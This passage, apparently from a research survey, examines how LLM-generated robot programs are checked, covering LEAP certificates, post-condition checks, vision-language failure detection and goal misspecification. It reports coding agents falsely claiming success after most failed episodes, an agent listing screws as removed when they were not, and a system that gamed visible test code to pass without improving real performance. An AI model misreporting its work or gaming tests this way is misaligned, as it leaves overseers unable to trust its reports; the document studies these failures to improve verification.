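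At 15 N, even the full cup satisfies this condition, but LEAP rejected a plan to lift it by the rim because the task also required the cup to stay within 2° of upright. A cup held by its rim hangs to one side of the fingers, so its weight tends to tip it. With water in the cup, the fingers would have to reach 26 mm down the side instead of 13 mm. The handle would not work either, because the grip would need 43 mm of contact and the bar is only 23 mm long. That left a grasp around the side, which the robot used to lift the full cup. When GPT-6 Astra controlled the arm directly, it put the gripper's fingers into the water.

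The cup only illustrates the method. A person chose the grasps for the empty cup and set the finger opening and final lift height for the full one, which the verifier had not checked.

### How well LEAP worked, and what its certificate leaves out

In the main test on a real arm, the robot had to put a tennis ball, a baseball or a golf ball into a bowl and then place the bowl on a plate. LEAP completed 13 of 15 attempts. GPT-6 Astra, which controlled the arm directly by choosing one target position at a time, completed 5. This comparison doesn't show how LEAP would do against a program that had passed a symbolic check.

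Fan and colleagues also tested LEAP on 30 trajectories that human operators had recorded for these tasks by remote control, half of them successful. LEAP classified all 30 correctly before they ran, whereas GPT-6 Astra classified only 2 correctly. Guessing would have got about 15 right, so the score of 2 may reflect a problem with the prompt or the scoring, and it makes a poor baseline. LEAP accepted none of the 15 failures, but with so few in the test, its true false acceptance rate could still be as high as about 18%.

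A certificate covers only the constraints that the language model has written. If the model forgets one, the verifier can't miss it. Fan and colleagues list four other things that a certificate doesn't cover:

- whether the true scene lies within the intervals
- whether the robot follows its commands accurately enough
- whether the constraints also hold between the points of the motion that the verifier checked
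- whether real contact follows the chosen physical laws

If the fingers are wet, for instance, the real coefficient of friction might be 0.2. They could then hold at most 6 N, and the full cup would slip even though the program was certified.

Results in simulation suggest that these gaps matter. On 200 test cases from LIBERO-Pro, LEAP succeeded in 61.5% when it looked at the scene once and then acted. The other 77 cases failed even though the robot only carries out motions that the verifier has admitted. Some of these motions may have had only a favourable estimate, and in some cases the solver may have found no motion at all. When LEAP could look and plan again, it corrected 67 of the 77 failures and reached 95.0%. The language model it uses, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded in 48.0% when it controlled the arm directly. On another benchmark, RoboDojo, LEAP carried out only certified motions and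 succeeded in 73.8% of 420 episodes. The failures include episodes in which it found nothing it could certify.

LEAP can also reject good motions. Fan and colleagues wrote constraints for recorded demonstrations of several tasks and checked the recordings against them. One analysis covered 58 rejected recordings. Video existed for 28 of them, and all 28 demonstrations had succeeded. Some recordings were corrupt, and others contained values slightly outside the range the system had learned from earlier examples.

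### A skill fails although its preconditions held

A grasp can slip even if the hand was empty and the mug was within reach. The checker has already added `Holding(mug)` to its list by then, and every later step relies on it. Li and colleagues describe a robot that dismantled electric-vehicle batteries. In one version of the system, 11 of the 13 failures on the harder task were false reports of success, in which the agent's inventory listed screws as removed when they were still in place.

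Bai and colleagues show how much execution can suffer outside simulation. They tested Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Astra. In some versions of the test, the agent commanded one action at a time and then saw the result. In others, it could combine several actions in a Python program. These are the success rates in per cent on five tasks that exist in both a simulated and a real form:

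| Agent and method | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, one action at a time | 66.7 | 42.0 |
| Claude Code, programs | 90.0 | 36.0 |
| Codex, one action at a time | 73.3 | 60.0 |
| Codex, programs | 73.3 | 56.0 |

The experiment had no symbolic checker, so the drop doesn't measure false acceptances. The real tasks also used somewhat different objects. But Claude Code's performance fell far more with programs, which had been its better method in simulation. Bai and colleagues attribute this to noisy depth measurements, small calibration errors and slipping grasps, which leave the robot with more to correct. In one case, a program placed three dominoes without checking the gaps between them, and Claude Code wrongly declared the task complete. In successful attempts, the robot often placed an object, inspected it and nudged it into position.

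The agents often claimed success after failing. In simulation, they did so in 82.1% of Claude Code's failed episodes and 70.9% of Codex's. The last camera images often showed the failure. On 23 tasks where those images normally show the outcome, GPT-6 Astra looked at them in a new session, without the history of the episode, and recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. The agents had made most of these claims without looking again.

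An obvious remedy is to measure after each skill whether it had its intended effect, as the run-time checks in Predictive Code World do. Bai and colleagues added such post-condition checks for grasping and placing, based on the robot's own readings and its camera measurements. The checks agreed with 88.6% of 149 labels that people had verified, including 97.3% for grasps but only 80.0% for placements. They hardly improved the results, though. The reported percentages fit these counts, with 60 simulated episodes per version:

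| Version | Successes | Failures that ended with a claim of success |
|---|---|---|
| No post-condition check | 44 | 14 of 16 |
| Agent receives a report of each failed action | 44 | 13 of 16 |
| Agent receives a report and the system retries the action | 40 | 15 of 20 |

The share of failures with a false claim fell from 87.5% to 75.0% because the last row has more failures, while the number of false claims stayed about the same. The difference between 44 and 40 successes could easily be due to chance.

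The result is weak partly because detecting a failed grasp doesn't repair it. Only 2 of the 32 automatic corrections recovered a failed grasp, perhaps because the second attempt often had the same problem as the first. The task can also fail even when every action succeeds. For example, each domino may be standing where the robot released it, but the chain still breaks if one gap is too wide.

### How well do vision-language models detect failure?

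A system could also give a recording of the whole attempt to a vision-language model and ask whether the task succeeded. FailBench tests how reliable such verdicts are. It contains 2,197 robot-arm attempts from 14 public sources, and about half are failures. Most of the failures happened during ordinary operation, and the rest were staged or created by editing successful recordings.

Navasardyan and colleagues compared 13 models by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model judges correctly. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77, and guessing scores 0.50. Models did well when the outcome depended on something a camera can see, such as which object had moved, and badly when it depended on physical contact. On assembly tasks, such as fitting a part into place, no model scored above 0.60.

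Models trained specifically to detect robot failures did worse than nearly all the general-purpose ones. One of them, RoboFAC-7B, has a published accuracy of 80.6%, but about 80% of the attempts in that test were failures, so always answering "failure" would have scored about the same. On a balanced set of 60 attempts from the same source, RoboFAC-7B labelled 58 as failures.

The general-purpose models tended to err in the opposite direction. Navasardyan and colleagues read some of the written reasoning of Gemma 4, a strong model, and found that it usually treated unclear cases as successes. In one recording, an apple falls on the way to a bowl and never appears again, but the model's output described it as being in the bowl. Longer reasoning didn't seem to help, as the wrong answers came with more reasoning than the right ones.

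Two attempts to improve the verdicts brought small gains. Cropping the images to the area that decides the outcome raised Gemini's score from 0.773 to 0.797. It corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. A majority vote among the three best models scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best one alone, at about three times the cost.

Gemini 3 Flash dates from 2025, and newer models probably do better. In RUIBench, GPT-6 Astra confirmed 95.4% of Claude Code's true claims of success and 98.7% of Codex's. Its balanced accuracy, which also counts the false claims it recognised, was about 0.83 for Claude Code and 0.90 for Codex. But Bai and colleagues left out tasks whose outcome is hard to see in the final images, so we can learn little from these figures about contact, where the models in FailBench were weakest.

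### Something changes after the check

A program that starts from correct facts and uses reliable skills can still fail if the world changes before it finishes, for example because somebody closes a drawer. RUIBench includes this problem by letting the simulated world continue while the agent thinks. The language model takes 8 seconds of simulated time for each response, and some events last only 16 to 20 seconds, so the agent can respond about twice before they end.

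One of the benchmark's control experiments isolates this cause. Bai and colleagues wrote scripts that had access to the simulator's true state and solved every mission in the experiment. In 15 of these missions, the target or the instruction changes partway through. When the scripts ignored these changes, they solved only 2 of the 15.

The program has to observe the scene again while it is running, because the scene changes after the program starts. A faster check beforehand wouldn't help. One task on the real robot was a game of Simon Says in which the target moves while the agent thinks. Codex solved all five layouts with one type of program, which tracked the target in the camera images as it ran.

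Assertions like those in ProgPrompt may be enough to handle slower changes if they test each call's preconditions just before the robot makes the call. The drawer in the mug program could then cause a failure only if it closed during the movement.

### The goal is not what the user meant

Suppose a user asks the robot to put the mug away and means the cupboard, but the language model writes `In(mug, drawer)` as the goal. The program passes the check and every skill works, but the mug ends up in the drawer instead of the cupboard.

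A planner can still find plans for such goals. Li and colleagues cite a test called Planetarium, in which GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning tasks into PDDL. A planner could solve 94.4% of the resulting problems, but only 24.8% matched their descriptions. At least nine in ten of the wrong translations were therefore solvable, so looking for a plan would not have exposed them. GPT-4o is an old model, and current ones surely make fewer such mistakes, but solvability is still no better as evidence that a goal is correct.

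Goals written by people can be wrong too. Li and colleagues report on an audit of seven robot simulation benchmarks that found 22 bugs, some of them in the success tests. One test counted a bottle as placed in a bin when the robot had knocked it off the table.

Repeated revision can make a wrong goal more harmful, because the system learns to satisfy the test. Li and colleagues describe an experiment in which a system improved a robot agent's library of skills on 16 tasks whose success tests disagreed with their instructions. When the system could see the tests' code, the agent passed 51.6% of test episodes, compared with 27.8% when the system learned only whether each attempt succeeded. When the researchers judged the same episodes by tests that matched the instructions, the rates were 45.0% and 47.2%, respectively. Seeing the code nearly doubled the original score without making the robot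 any better at following the instructions.

LEAP prevents one form of this by letting its language model revise the measurements and the other constraints after a failed search, but not the goal. This doesn't correct a goal that was wrong from the start. The most direct safeguard is for the user to read the goal in ordinary language before the robot starts. For repeated tasks, one could also test the goal against a few final states that should count as failures, such as the mug in the wrong place.

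### Which check catches which cause?

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour and found that the fewer resources a verdict takes and the earlier it comes, the weaker it tends to be as evidence that the task has succeeded. People's judgements track the task's purpose most closely, but their time is expensive. A model's own confidence takes almost no effort to obtain, but it describes the model more than the task. Formal checks are easy to repeat and can give strong guarantees, provided that the rules, the measured state and the assumptions about physics are right. The survey compared published methods and did not run them on a common test, but the systems in this section fit the pattern.

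Adding every available check does not always help, because false alarms also do harm. Li and colleagues cite a study of monitors for neural networks that control robots directly. Even for a monitor that detected every failure immediately, the harm from unnecessary resets would outweigh the benefit once false alarms exceeded about 2% to 3% of cases. A real monitor with a false alarm rate of 7.25% did worse than never intervening. The right combination of checks therefore depends on which failures are likely and how much damage they would do.

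| Why the program fails | Check that can catch it | Cost of the check |
|---|---|---|
| The starting facts are wrong | a second camera view or a physical test before the program starts | robot time, and a delay before every task |
| The facts omit size, reach or clearance | a run in a physics simulator, as in the RobotStudio study | an accurate 3D model of the workplace, which experts have to prepare and update |
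| The facts omit weight or friction | constraints over intervals, as in LEAP | a library of physical laws, measurements with error ranges, and some rejected good motions |
| A skill fails although its preconditions held | a measurement after each skill | sensing time after every step, false alarms, and a separate method of recovery |
| Every skill works but the task is incomplete | a look at the final scene by a person or a vision-language model | a person's time, or a model call that often misses faults in contact |
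| Something changes after the check | a repeat of the precondition test just before each call, or continuous tracking | new sensor readings throughout the run, and programs that can react to them |
| The goal is not what the user meant | a review of the goal by the user, and final states that the goal must reject | a person's attention for every new kind of task |
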